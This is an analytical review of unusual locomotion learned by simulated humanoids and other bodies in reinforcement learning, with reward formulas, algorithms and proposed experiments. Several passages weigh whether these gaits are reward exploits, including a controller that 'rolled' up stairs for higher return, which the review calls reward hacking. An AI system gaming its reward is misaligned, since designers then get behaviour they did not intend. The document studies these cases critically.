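A Humanoid can reach such a speed by hopping on one leg or shuffling backwards, and it loses no reward for its style. A swirling Humanoid loses reward whenever it moves sideways or doubles back, but it gets full credit for its net distance, and 12 to 15 metres in a 15-second episode is enough.

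A policy can also pass without staying up for the whole episode. At 5 metres per second, Humanoid earns about 11 points per step, so it reaches 6,000 after roughly 550 steps, even if it then falls over. The team averaged each reported return over 100 episodes, so a score of 6,000 may also combine long runs with early falls.

The policy with the goofy gait had a return of 11,600. Subtracting the 5,000-point bonus leaves 6,600 points for movement, which under the same weights means an average speed of 5.3 to 5.5 metres per second, or nearly 20 kilometres per hour. The Farama Foundation describes the task as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The policy did very well by that standard, and Mania and colleagues had found no higher Humanoid return in the literature. The gait isn't a reward exploit unless the designers also wanted it to look human, and if the physics was sound,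 it merely looks odd.

The same policy helps to classify the slower gaits, because it was also linear and was trained by the same method on the same task. A hopping Humanoid that scores 6,000 is therefore far below what a linear policy can achieve. Its gait may be a local optimum, or the policy may need more training. Mania and colleagues found slow seeds of both kinds, but they don't say which kind produced the hopping, the backward walking or the swirling. Training those policies for longer would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

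### Sideways and backward gaits from evolution strategies

A year before ARS, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, had reported a similar variety of gaits on Humanoid. Evolution strategies (ES) also adds random noise to a policy's weights, tries each change in both directions over whole episodes, and moves towards the changes that earned more. In its basic form the update is:

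θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ_i F_i ε_i

Here θ is the list of weights, ε_i is the noise added in trial i, F_i is the return from that trial, n is the number of trials and σ is the size of the noise. In practice the program replaces the returns with their ranks, so one unusually good or bad episode has less influence. Unlike ARS, ES trained neural networks.

According to Salimans and colleagues, ES learned a very wide variety of gaits on Humanoid, including walking sideways and backwards. The ES and ARS reports come from separate teams using different code, but the algorithms are related, since ARS is a deliberate simplification of ES. Both teams report backward walking. Sideways walking appears only in the ES paper, and one-legged hopping and swirling only in the ARS paper, though both teams give their lists as examples.

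In the first version of the ES paper, from March 2017, Salimans and colleagues write that the unusual gaits ended with 70% to 100% of the best achievable performance. The September revision omits this detail. Since the best of these gaits matched the best achievable performance, only the lower-scoring ones need explaining as local optima. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), which announced the work, includes videos of several Humanoids and attributes the variety of gaits to the local optimum that each run reached.

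If the 70% figure refers to total return, it includes the survival bonus, so the unusual gaits may be much slower than the best one. For example, if the best policy earned 10,000 and an unusual one 7,000, and both stayed up throughout, each total would include a survival bonus of 5,000. The best policy would then have earned 5,000 from movement and the unusual one 2,000, which means the unusual gait travelled at about 40% of the speed. The paper doesn't give the returns behind the percentages or the number of policies with each gait.

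### The comparison with TRPO

In both versions of the ES paper, Salimans and colleagues state that unusual gaits are never observed with TRPO, the policy gradient method they used for comparison. They take this as a sign that ES explores in a qualitatively different way.

"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" gives little evidence for its claim that unusual Humanoid gaits are never observed with TRPO. Its comparison of ES and TRPO covers six tasks, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but not Humanoid. The paper doesn't report how many Humanoid policies the team trained with TRPO or how many they watched. Training speed probably affected what they saw. With 1,440 processor cores, ES could solve Humanoid in 10 minutes, while established methods took about a day. A team with that hardware could train about 144 ES policies, one after another, in the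 time needed for a single run of an established method. Even if odd gaits were equally common under both methods, the team would be much more likely to notice them with ES.

The number of independent runs is uncertain even for ES. The 10-minute figure is a median over seven repeats, and Mania and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't say whether those repeats used different seeds.

There are still good reasons to expect ES and TRPO to differ. TRPO explores by adding randomness to each command, and OpenAI notes that policy gradient methods often begin by jittering on the spot for a long time. ES adds noise to the weights instead, as did the HalfCheetah runs in which DDPG abandoned its inverted wiggle. Noise in the weights lets the program try a wider range of behaviour, which can remove a strange gait from HalfCheetah and produce strange gaits in the humanoid. The wider search helps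 the program find a gait that earns far more reward than the rest, but when several gaits earn about the same, different runs can end in different ones.

TRPO's commands stay partly random during training, which may also reduce the reward some gaits earn. A Humanoid balancing on one leg has little margin for error, so a hop that works well with exact commands might end in a fall with noisy ones, and training would then favour a sturdier gait. Neither team tested this. Doing so would require many TRPO runs on Humanoid, scored by the same definition of an odd gait as the ES runs.

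### Did smoothed contacts help?

In the survey, Recht offers another explanation for the odd gaits, which is that these benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. Recht is particularly concerned that MuJoCo softens contact to run faster, which reduces the abrupt changes of force that make real walking hard to control. A gait that works in MuJoCo may therefore fail on a real robot.

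This smoothing plausibly explains why Humanoid is easier to train than a real robot would be. It explains the odd gaits less convincingly, since it should also make ordinary walking easier and would favour odd gaits only if it helped them more. One-legged hopping is the most likely to get such extra help, because every landing falls on the same foot and a softer impact might make it easier to keep balance. Backward walking is a weaker candidate because it involves no unusual impact and people can do it on real floors.

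The reward is enough to explain why training tolerates all these gaits, and odd gaits also occur without soft contact, as when Walker2d policies hopped or dragged a leg in DART. Recht's survey contains some evidence against blaming MuJoCo alone. Planners that replan at every step, as PETS does, have also controlled humanoids in MuJoCo, and Recht finds that their walking looks considerably better than the usual gaits from reinforcement learning. So the simulator allows better-looking walking. But the planners had a model of the body, and Recht doesn't establish that they used the same reward, so the comparison can't rule out that contact contributes to the odd gaits.

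The jittering Ant in *The Open Ant* shows that policies can exploit MuJoCo's contact settings, but Recht doesn't describe a test for Humanoid like the one Lupu and colleagues ran on their Ant.

Training Humanoid again with the same reward but different contacts would separate the two explanations. A researcher could run ARS with the same 100 seeds twice, once with MuJoCo's default contacts and once with stiffer contacts and a shorter time step. Instead of judging gaits from video, the researcher could measure the angle between the direction the body faces and the direction it travels, the total amount it turns, and the share of ground contact made by each foot. If hopping, backward walking and swirling remained about as common, the reward and the search method would be enough to explain them. If they became rare while ordinary walking survived, that would strongly support Recht's explanation.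 The result could also differ between gaits, with contact mattering for hopping but not for walking backwards.

One hundred seeds per condition would be enough to detect a large effect. If the rate of odd gaits fell from 25% to 10%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 45 minutes per run, the 200 runs would take 150 hours on the team's 48-processor machine, plus extra time for the shorter simulation steps.

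Replaying the finished policies under stiffer contacts would take much less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret. A linear policy tuned to one set of contact forces might fall after a small change whatever its gait, so the replay would need ordinary walkers for comparison and would be evidence against hopping only if the hoppers fell much more often. Retraining in a different engine avoids that problem and is practical, since kayuksel has already adapted ARS to Brax in *Augmented Random Search on Brax Physics Engine*. But changing engines usually changes more than the contacts, so altering MuJoCo's own contact settings would better isolate their effect.

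A third set of runs could add reward terms that discourage the odd gaits directly. The humanoid reward in osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small software project, has separate penalties for spinning, sideways drift, limping and backward motion, plus a reward for alternating the legs. Training with such terms would probably suppress the odd gaits whatever their cause, so the result would reveal little about why they arose. Scoring the new policies under Humanoid's original reward would be more informative. If they earned more than the hoppers and swirlers, ARS had missed better gaits, but if they earned less, the odd gaits were the more effective way to earn the original reward.

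## Humanoids that run with flailing arms

In July 2017, DeepMind released a video of a simulated humanoid that runs and jumps through obstacle courses while waving its arms in the air. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained the humanoid with a close relative of TRPO. Salimans and colleagues had said that TRPO never produces unusual Humanoid gaits.

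### Obstacle courses and a simple reward

Heess and colleagues tested whether training in varied surroundings could produce complex movement without a carefully designed reward. In MuJoCo, they trained a planar walker with 6 motors, a quadruped with 8 and a humanoid with 21, four more than the Gym humanoid. Each episode took place on a newly generated course. The humanoid's courses had hurdles, gaps, uneven ground and walls to run around. Its policy received the usual readings from the body and a map of ground heights up to 5.6 metres ahead.

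The algorithm was a distributed version of PPO, which works like this:

1. Many copies of the program, called workers, run the current policy on their own courses.
2. For each command, a worker estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the program had predicted.
3. The worker calculates a change to the weights that would make commands with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
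4. A central program averages these changes, applies them and sends out the new policy.

In simplified form, training tries to increase

J(θ) = Σ_t [π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)] A_t − λ KL(π_old, π_θ)

The fraction compares how likely the new and old policies are to give command a_t in state s_t, and A_t is the advantage. KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The program raises λ when the policy changes too fast and lowers it when it changes too slowly.

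The policy update uses a single advantage for the whole body, so if the humanoid runs well while an arm happens to be waving, both the leg and arm commands become more likely. Over enough data, such coincidences should cancel out, but not perfectly.

The humanoid's reward at each step was

r = min(v_x, 4) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v_x is the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed, y the distance from the centre of the track and ‖u‖² the sum of the squared motor commands. The last term is the survival bonus, which is so small that standing still earns almost nothing, unlike in Gym. The speed reward usually stopped rising at 4 metres per second.

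The rewards for the walker and the quadruped include a term for keeping the torso upright, but the humanoid's reward has no posture term. Heess and colleagues say they adapted the three formulas from earlier work and did not tune them to produce particular behaviours. They tried two termination rules for the humanoid, one based on the distance between its head and feet and the other on the height of its head, but neither restricts the arms.

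### Who described the arms

Heess and colleagues report that the humanoid is prone to exploit looseness in the task or get stuck in local optima, which leads to "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Its behaviour varied much more between runs with identical settings but different seeds than that of the other two bodies. Where differences in behaviour went with differences in learning speed and final return, the team reads them as a sign of local optima. It suggests that the other differences were alternative solutions. The paper never mentions the humanoid's arms, so it doesn't place arm-waving in either group, and it doesn't count the gaits.

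On each terrain, the team also obtained several policies that scored well and looked good. They chose the clips to illustrate different strategies, including less attractive ones, so the video can't show how common flailing was.

DeepMind's later descriptions are just as general. The announcement, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments* (Heess, Merel and Wang, 2017), explained that movements learned from scratch often don't look human. Five years later, *From motor control to embodied intelligence* called the movements amusing but unnatural, and impractical for robots.

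The descriptions of the arms come from viewers. The Science Space Robots blog post *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* says that the legs move in a familiar way while the arms flail at random or stay above the head, and that this would waste energy. In *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, Bellegarda and Byl (2019) call the flailing "a probable local optimum". They based this on the video and had no returns for a humanoid that moved its arms less.

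They did have such a comparison for their own robot, Robosimian, which skates on four limbs and has 28 motors. When they trained it with PPO to control every joint, it typically sank close to the ground and waved a rear limb in the air while skating on the other three. When the policy instead moved the skates directly, within a small range, the robot scored much higher on the same forward-speed reward, so it was capable of a better gait than the limb-waving one. This makes it plausible that the humanoid's flailing is also a local optimum, but the humanoid's arms don't normally touch the ground, so it loses less by waving them.

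### What flailing costs and what it could gain

The reward formula allows a rough estimate of the penalty for flailing. Suppose that motor commands range from −1 to 1 and that each arm has three motors, as in Gym's Humanoid. Running both arms at full command then subtracts 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 points per step. That is only 3% of the roughly 3.9 points per step that a humanoid moving at 4 metres per second receives before control penalties. Under Gym's current reward, full arm commands subtract about 0.1 points per step, and less than 0.1 metres per second of extra speed would offset this.

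The reward allows flailing, but that alone doesn't explain why it happens. The arm movements may do nothing useful. PPO could reinforce a random wave that coincided with a good run, and the effect of such a small penalty might be hard to separate from the much larger effects of the legs and the terrain.

The other possibility is that the arms help the body balance. As one leg swings forward and the other back, they give the body angular momentum about its vertical axis. The total obeys

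d(L_legs + L_torso + L_arms)/dt = M

where each L is the angular momentum of one part of the body and M is the twisting effect of the forces from the ground. In mid-air M is zero, so if the legs' contribution changes, the torso or the arms must change by the opposite amount. On the ground, the foot can also supply the twist, but it may slip. Arms that swing against the legs reduce the need for either.

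Once the humanoid reaches the speed cap, flailing can't increase its speed reward, but it could still increase the total reward by preventing falls. A hundred steps of full arm commands incur a penalty of 12 points, about what the humanoid receives for three steps of running. Even clumsy arm movements would increase the total reward if a hundred steps of them delayed a fall by more than about three steps.

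The poses from which training episodes start may also affect the gait. Merel, Tassa and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in the same month in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017), using a more complex humanoid with 56 motorised joint movements. They rewarded it for running forward and started its episodes from either randomised poses or poses recorded from people. Starting from randomised poses, it learned an "extremely unnatural sideways skip", while human poses led to a gait that was still awkward but visibly more natural. They describe the effect as dramatic and reliable.

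The reward was the same in both cases, so the lack of a posture term can't fully explain the skip. Merel and colleagues don't discuss the arms separately or give the returns of the two gaits, which would show whether the skip was a local optimum. They seem to have used TRPO. If so, the skip is a direct counterexample to Salimans and colleagues' claim, though on a different humanoid.

The arms were also hard to control when Merel and colleagues rewarded the humanoid for resembling recorded human motion. Their first attempts compared joint angles, and the arms moved jerkily, more so than the legs. The team suspected that small errors at each joint added up between the torso and the hands. The movement looked much better after they switched to measurements that included the positions of the hands, feet and head.

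### Experiments with fixed and moving arms

Nobody appears to have retrained Heess and colleagues' humanoid with its arms locked or with a separate penalty on arm motion. The computing required was once a good reason not to, as Irpan notes that the original policies took 64 workers more than 100 hours to train. Training now takes far fewer resources, and researchers have compared different arm conditions on other bodies.

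Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a 25-kilogram robot whose arms make up about 23% of its weight. They trained one PPO policy for the legs and another for the arms, running 4,096 simulations in parallel, and 400 rounds of training took about eight minutes. The leg policy earned reward mainly for following a commanded speed, while the arm policy earned reward for keeping the body's angular momentum close to a target and for damping unwanted rotation.

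The team compared this controller with one that had fixed arms and one that had movable arms but no reward for controlling angular momentum. Over ten walking steps, the arms trained to control rotation produced the smallest peak twisting moment between foot and floor. Movable arms trained without this reward produced a larger peak than fixed arms. The arms trained to control rotation also helped the robot recover from random twisting disturbances, with a success rate about 23% higher than with fixed arms.

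Arms can therefore stabilise a humanoid, but free arms don't automatically do so. This doesn't settle what happened in the 2017 video, because the two humanoids were trained differently. Without the momentum reward, the arms in Lee and colleagues' design seem to have been trained only on smoothness terms, so they weren't rewarded for helping the robot walk. Heess and colleagues trained a single policy for the whole body, which could earn more reward if the arms prevented a fall.

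A simulation of running gives a similar ranking for rotation. In *Active Arm Swing During Running Improves Rotational Stability of the Upper Body*, Koo, Ogihara and Koo (2025) trained a human model with 150 muscles to imitate one recreational runner. They then retrained it with its arm muscles switched off, and again with its arms fixed across its chest.

| Arms | Torso rotation relative to pelvis | Energy used (joules per kilogram per metre) |
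|---|---|---|
| Active | 30.5° | 5.52 |
| Limp | 75.0° | 5.73 |
| Fixed | 51.1° | 5.82 |

Swinging the arms took energy, but it saved more in the legs and torso. The comparison may favour active arms, because in all three conditions the legs had to imitate a person swinging their arms. It also tests a human arm swing, which is quite different from random flailing.

Large arm swings can help people too. In *Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking*, De Graaf, Hubert and colleagues (2019) had 12 people walk on a treadmill with arm swings ranging from restricted to exaggerated. Angular momentum about the vertical axis generally fell as the swing grew, except at the largest swing. A humanoid's arm movements could therefore look excessive and still reduce rotation if they were well timed. Measuring the angular momentum of the arms and legs in the 2017 policies would show whether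 the arm movements had this effect.

*Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that learned to swing each arm forward with the opposite leg, as people do, instead of flailing, even though no reward term or recorded motion guided its arms. The reward did include terms for saving energy, and the paper suggests that the arm swing may save energy, as it may in people.

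A stronger energy penalty may not be enough to calm a humanoid's movements, though. In *Learning to Get Up* (2022), simulated humanoids with strong motors learned unnatural, violent ways of standing up, and adding an energy penalty had minimal effect unless training also gradually weakened the motors. Standing up is a different task from running, but the result is a reason to test a penalty on the arms before assuming it would work.

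### How people rate the gaits

In recent work, controllers that earn high return can still move unnaturally. The clearest evidence is a user study in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), which compared two ways of training a simulated humanoid with 56 motorised joint movements. The baseline, TD-MPC2, plans with a learned model of the body and is given no data on human movement. *TD-GRPC* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2 has also made a simulated robot run backwards. The 2024 paper's own method, Puppeteer, first trains a low-level controller to follow 836 clips of human motion. A second controller then learns the task by sending the first target positions for the head, hands and feet.

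Both methods earned reward in proportion to forward speed on five courses: a corridor, hurdles, walls, gaps and stairs. The study showed 46 students two pairs of ten-second clips from each course, in random order, and asked which clip looked more natural and human-like. Of the 460 answers, 449 (97.6%) favoured Puppeteer, 9 rated the clips equal and 2 favoured TD-MPC2. (The main text gives slightly different percentages, but these are the counts in the full results.)

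Average returns over three seeds were similar on the four courses other than the stairs, even though people could easily tell the gaits apart. On the stairs, TD-MPC2 earned a higher return by moving faster, but it "rolled" up them while Puppeteer walked. The paper calls this reward hacking, and it fits the definition of a reward exploit because the unwanted gait had the higher return. It is unclear exactly what the rolling involved, since an episode was supposed to end if anything except a foot touched the floor.

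The near-unanimous vote is strong evidence about those ten pairs of clips but weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because the paper doesn't explain how the clips were chosen, and showing the same pair to 46 people doesn't increase the number of training runs compared. The students also judged whole bodies, so their answers don't show how much the arms mattered.

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later extended such ratings to other kinds of movement. Thirty annotators rated how human the movement looked in 1,000 motion sequences from 11 humanoid models and 10 people. Every sequence was transferred to the same type of digital body so that the annotators judged the movement and not the robot's appearance. Relating such ratings to reward would also require each policy's return.

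Gait comparisons also need to control for speed, because a gait that looks odd at a run may look normal at a walk. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of robots and people used isolated or uncontrolled walking speeds, and proposes measuring joint motion and forces across a range of speeds.

*Predictive Style Matching* (2026) avoids much of this problem by giving its simulated humanoids the same speed commands. It measures how far their motion is from a human recording, allowing for differences in timing. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed the commands about as accurately as a method that also learned a human style, but it produced upper-body motion about eight times as far from the recording (2.41 against 0.31) and a gait about four times as far (0.81 against 0.21). The unnatural motion didn't make the humanoid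 much less stable, and humanoids trained with either method rarely fell when pushed. A controller that closely tracked the human recording produced the most natural-looking motion, but its humanoid fell far more often under moderate pushes.

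## A Humanoid that moves on its hips once falling is allowed

The standard Humanoid has to stay on its feet to keep earning reward, because the episode ends when its torso drops to 1 metre. Sumeet Batra and colleagues, who published a learning algorithm called PPGA in 2024, removed that rule. The Humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground. *AI Finds A Way* quotes the researchers describing the motion as "kind of like it's gliding on the ground".

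PPGA is a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for many different ways of moving. The researchers wanted to see what it would find if falling were allowed, not to train a fast walker.

### How quality-diversity search works

A quality-diversity algorithm needs a score, usually the return, and a few measures that describe how the body behaves. It divides the possible values of the measures into cells and tries to find the best policy for each cell. For a cell e, the goal is

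maximise f(θ) subject to m(θ) ∈ e

where θ is the policy's list of weights, f is its return and m is its list of measures. Batra and colleagues measured the share of time that each foot spent on the ground:

m_i = (1/T) Σ_t c_i(t)

Here c_i(t) is 1 if foot i touches the ground at step t and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of steps. A Humanoid standing still scores 1 for both feet. One that hops on its left leg might score 0.5 for the left foot and 0 for the right. Hoppers and walkers therefore belong in different cells, so they don't compete. With augmented random search, whether the Humanoid hopped depended on the random seed, but a quality-diversity algorithm keeps the best hopper it finds even if walking earns far more reward.

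Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced a simple algorithm of this kind, called MAP-Elites:

1. The program creates some random controllers, simulates each one, and records its score and its cell.
2. It stores a controller if the cell is empty or if the controller beats the one already there.
3. It picks a stored controller at random, copies it, changes the copy slightly and simulates it.
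4. The copy goes to whichever cell matches its behaviour, which may not be its parent's cell, and the rule in step 2 applies again.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, often millions of times.

A mediocre controller in one cell can therefore lead to a good one in another. Cully and colleagues tested this benefit on a six-legged robot by comparing MAP-Elites with random sampling of controllers. They ran the comparison eight times, with 20 million simulations per method each time. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling filled about 8,600 with gaits averaging 0.06.

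Those controllers had only 36 adjustable numbers. A neural network has thousands of weights, and random changes rarely improve it, so PPGA uses PPO to find useful directions of change:

1. The program starts from one policy, the search policy, and runs it in many simulations at once.
2. PPO estimates one change to the weights that would raise the return, and one change for each foot that would raise its contact time. It can do this because contact time is an average over steps, so the program can treat each step of contact as a reward.
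3. The program mixes these changes in random proportions to create a batch of new policies. For the two feet, each has the weights θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂. A negative c₁ or c₂ produces a policy that should use that foot less.
4. It simulates the new policies and stores those that improve the archive.
5. It adjusts the proportions towards the mixtures that improved the archive most.
6. It trains the search policy further in that direction and repeats the process. If progress stops, it restarts from a stored policy.

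The branching in step 3 explains the last word of the algorithm's full name, Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence. An arborescence is a tree.

PPGA rewards new behaviour, but it also uses the return to choose which policy keeps each cell of its archive. *AI Finds A Way* leaves out this second half of the method when it presents PPGA as rewarding new behaviour instead of success at the task. In the published tests, PPGA's best Humanoid policy earned four times as much reward as the best policy from the methods it was compared with.

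### Why zero contact seemed impossible

The researchers wanted gaits for every value of foot contact, but they assumed that some values, such as 0, were unreachable because a foot that never touches the ground "does not make sense". A two-legged body can keep one foot off the ground by hopping on the other, but it can keep both off only if something other than its feet carries its weight.

In a steady gait, the upward force from the ground must average to the body's weight W over time. If the body touches the ground for a share d of the time, the average force during contact is W/d. For example, if each foot is down 5% of the time and the two are never down together, d is 0.1 and the legs must push with an average of ten times the body's weight during contact. The required force grows without limit as d approaches zero, but the motors can produce only limited torque.

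This argument does not apply if another part of the body carries the weight. The termination rule had prevented that, because a Humanoid sitting on its hips has its torso well below the 1-metre limit. Without the rule, the Humanoid could rest on its hips at any speed, and the measure counted only its feet.

The account gives the contact time as "near 0" for each foot, which fits a body that starts upright. If the feet stayed on the ground only for the first half-second of a 15-second episode, while the Humanoid toppled, each foot's contact time would be about 0.03 of the episode.

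### The hexapod that walked on its elbows

Years earlier, a six-legged robot had surprised Cully's team in a similar way. The team wanted a robot that could recover from a broken leg within two minutes by trying gaits from a collection prepared in simulation. The robot had 18 motors, three per leg, which moved in a fixed rhythm set by 36 numbers. Each simulated gait ran for 5 seconds and was scored by the distance the robot covered in a chosen direction.

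The measures were the contact times of the six feet, each sorted into one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. For each full collection, MAP-Elites ran for 40 million iterations in the Open Dynamics Engine simulator, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

One of the cells required all six feet to stay off the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this cell would be impossible to fill. When MAP-Elites filled it, the team watched a video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. Cully and colleagues don't describe the gait in their paper, whose video captions mention only "more unexpected forms of locomotion". But the story is first-hand, because Jeff Clune worked on both the robot and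 the collection, which links to the video.

"Zero" contact was approximate here too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains that the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over. The cells were also coarse, so if the program rounded each contact time to the nearest of the five values, a foot could touch the ground up to 12.5% of the time and still count as zero.

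Neither source reports that the real robot walked on its elbows, and the physical tests were poorly suited to detecting this gait. The robot estimated its distance with a camera on its back, and flipping over could produce readings that were wrong by several metres. The team therefore replaced any reading below zero or above two metres with zero, so a successful upside-down walk might have counted as a failure.

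### Whether the hip gait is an exploit

*AI Finds A Way* groups the hip gait with other cases of agents exploiting weaknesses in their environment. It describes the gait right after a hide-and-seek experiment in which simulated players used errors in MuJoCo's physics to ride on boxes and push ramps through walls. In a passage linking the two, the paper attributes both to agents exploiting bugs in the physics code.

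The researchers don't mention a bug. They removed a rule, and the Humanoid did something the rule had prevented. The summary at the end of the same group of cases also describes unusual gaits found after reset conditions were removed. The introduction to the story describes agents that "bypass human-authored guardrails", but in this case the researchers had already removed the guardrail.

A simulator fault could still have helped the Humanoid move this way. Gliding along on the hips may depend on unrealistically low friction, and the account doesn't name the simulator or report any test with different contact settings or a shorter time step. The published PPGA experiments used Brax, in which HalfCheetah tends to push itself forward off its back knee, so the choice of simulator could matter. But the basic movement is physically plausible, since some babies shuffle along on their bottoms before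 they can walk.

Comparing the returns of the odd and intended gaits, the usual test for a reward exploit, doesn't work well for quality-diversity search, because the hip gait only had to beat other policies in its own cell. It could have survived with a much lower return than upright walking. Its return would depend heavily on what happened to the survival bonus when the rule was removed. With the standard weights, an upright Humanoid moving at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 points per step before control costs: 5 from the bonus and 1.25 from its speed. If the bonus applied at any height, a Humanoid on its hips would earn the same at that speed. If the bonus still required a torso above 1 metre, it would earn only 1.25 and would have to reach 5 metres per second to match the upright gait. The account doesn't include details of the bonus, the return, the speed or the number of runs. *AI Finds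 A Way* lists the story as newly documented, so these details can't simply be taken from the published PPGA experiments.

An exploit also has to go against something the designer wanted. The Farama Foundation describes the standard Humanoid task as walking forward quickly without falling over, and a Humanoid moving on its hips clearly fails at that. But Batra and colleagues deliberately dropped the requirement not to fall. They wanted varied ways of moving across the whole range of foot contact, and the hip gait was one of them.

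*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* lists the hexapod's elbow-walking under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", a category for results that exceed expectations without subverting the researchers' intent or relying on a bug. *AI Finds A Way*, which Lehman and Clune also co-wrote, compares the hip gait to the hexapod's but calls it an exploit. "Unexpected, yet valid" describes both gaits better. On the available evidence, the hip gait merely looks odd, but this conclusion is provisional without a test of the physics.

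The same gait would be an exploit in a slightly different experiment. If a team wanted a collection of walking gaits for a real humanoid and described them only by foot contact, a policy that slid the robot along on its hips would meet the stated requirement but be useless. The team could prevent this by also measuring when other parts of the body touch the ground.

*AI Finds A Way* cites the resemblance between the two cases as evidence that creativity, "and even mischief", are the rule for AI agents. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because both algorithms were searching for unusual gaits. Each had a cell for zero foot contact and a procedure designed to fill every cell. The cases show that researchers can misjudge which behaviours are possible, but not how often an algorithm that simply maximises reward would produce such a gait.

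### What termination rules hide

*AI Finds A Way* points out that termination rules save computing time by ending episodes in which the body has fallen and can no longer make easy progress. Early in training, a Humanoid might fall after 50 steps. If the episode continued to 1,000 steps, the Humanoid would spend 95% of it on the ground. Ending each episode at the fall allows about 20 attempts for the same amount of simulation.

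The rules also make it easier to tell which commands were good. PPO judges a command partly by the rewards that follow it. If a Humanoid walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes about, the penalties for thrashing lower the estimated value of the earlier steps. With the standard Humanoid weights, this effect is small. Five seconds of thrashing at full command would subtract about 90 points, while ten seconds of walking at 1 metre per second would earn roughly 4,200. But random sliding and rolling would also change the speed reward, and this noise could make learning harder.

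Termination rules have the disadvantage of removing workable gaits along with failed ones. The rolling Hopper and wiggling Ant in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* are the clearest evidence that such gaits can perform as well as the usual ones. Neither gait came from an algorithm instructed to look for unusual behaviour.

This may also help explain why so many of the best-known odd gaits come from HalfCheetah, which has no termination rule. Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid may develop upright gaits as much because of their termination rules as because of any advantage of being upright.

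Removing the rule against falling doesn't always lead to crawling or sliding, because the result depends on which behaviour earns reward after a fall. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2d without the rule, and both learned to get up, but the reward also penalised the wrong torso height.

To test whether the survival bonus keeps Humanoid upright, a researcher could train it with ordinary PPO and no termination rule, using many seeds and two versions of the bonus. One would be paid at any height and the other only when the torso was above 1 metre. If Humanoids often slid on their hips in the first version but not in the second, the bonus would be what keeps them upright. If they rarely did so in either, the hip gait would be one that Humanoid can perform but ordinary training seldom finds.

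## Motor commands that jump between extremes

Some policies run their motors at full power in one direction or the other, or reverse them at almost every time step. Unlike an odd gait, this may not show on video. Engineers had noticed the preference for full power long before anyone studied it closely. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) found that extreme commands are often the best response to the reward.

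### Saturation and jitter

A command saturates when it reaches the lowest or highest permitted value. Bang-bang control uses only those two values. Jitter is rapid back-and-forth change in the command from one time step to the next, and it can occur at any strength.

Saturation and jitter can occur separately. A motor that pushes at full torque for ten steps and then pulls at full torque for ten is always saturated, but it reverses only once every ten steps. A motor that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 at every step jitters constantly but stays well within its limits.

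Jitter can be hard to see because the body smooths it out. If a torque reverses at regular intervals and no other force acts, the limb swings through an angle proportional to the square of the interval. Reversing at every time step therefore moves the limb a hundredth as far as reversing every ten time steps.

This may be why first-hand descriptions of a standard Hopper, Walker2d or Ant visibly vibrating seem to be missing from the literature. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018) lists jittering among the common faults of characters trained with deep reinforcement learning, but doesn't link it to a particular body. Sun and colleagues imply that their PPO-trained Walker2d bounced along on both legs, a much slower movement than jitter. The closest case is the Open Ant, which slid along by jittering its feet but isn't the standard Gym body.

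### Why extreme commands can be optimal

Seyde and colleagues explain saturation with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system in the best possible way. Take a body with one motor, whose command a lies between −1 and 1. Its state s changes over time as

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here f(s) is the change that would happen with the motor off, and g(s)a is the motor's contribution. Doubling the command doubles its effect. This is accurate for a jointed body in the air, though on the ground the contact forces also depend on the torque. The goal is to maximise the total of

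r(s) − c(a)

over the episode, where r(s) is the reward for the state, such as its forward speed, and c(a) is the cost of the command.

A theorem called Pontryagin's maximum principle turns this into a smaller problem at each moment. The best command has to maximise

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·[f(s) + g(s)a]

The list of numbers p gives the value of a small change in each part of the state, measured in future reward. Only two terms contain a, so the best command maximises

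ka − c(a), where k = p·g(s)

The number k is the future reward gained per unit of command. It can be negative, in which case the motor should pull the other way. The best command then depends on the cost:

- With no cost, ka is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. The best command is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative.
- With an absolute-value cost, c(a) = |a|, each unit of command costs 1 and earns |k|. If |k| is above 1, the best command is at a limit. If it is below 1, the best command is zero. Engineers call this bang-off-bang control.
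- With a quadratic cost, c(a) = a², the best command is where the slope k − 2a equals zero, which gives a = k/2. This is usually an intermediate value, but it reaches the limit once |k| is 2 or more.

The same reasoning extends to several motors.

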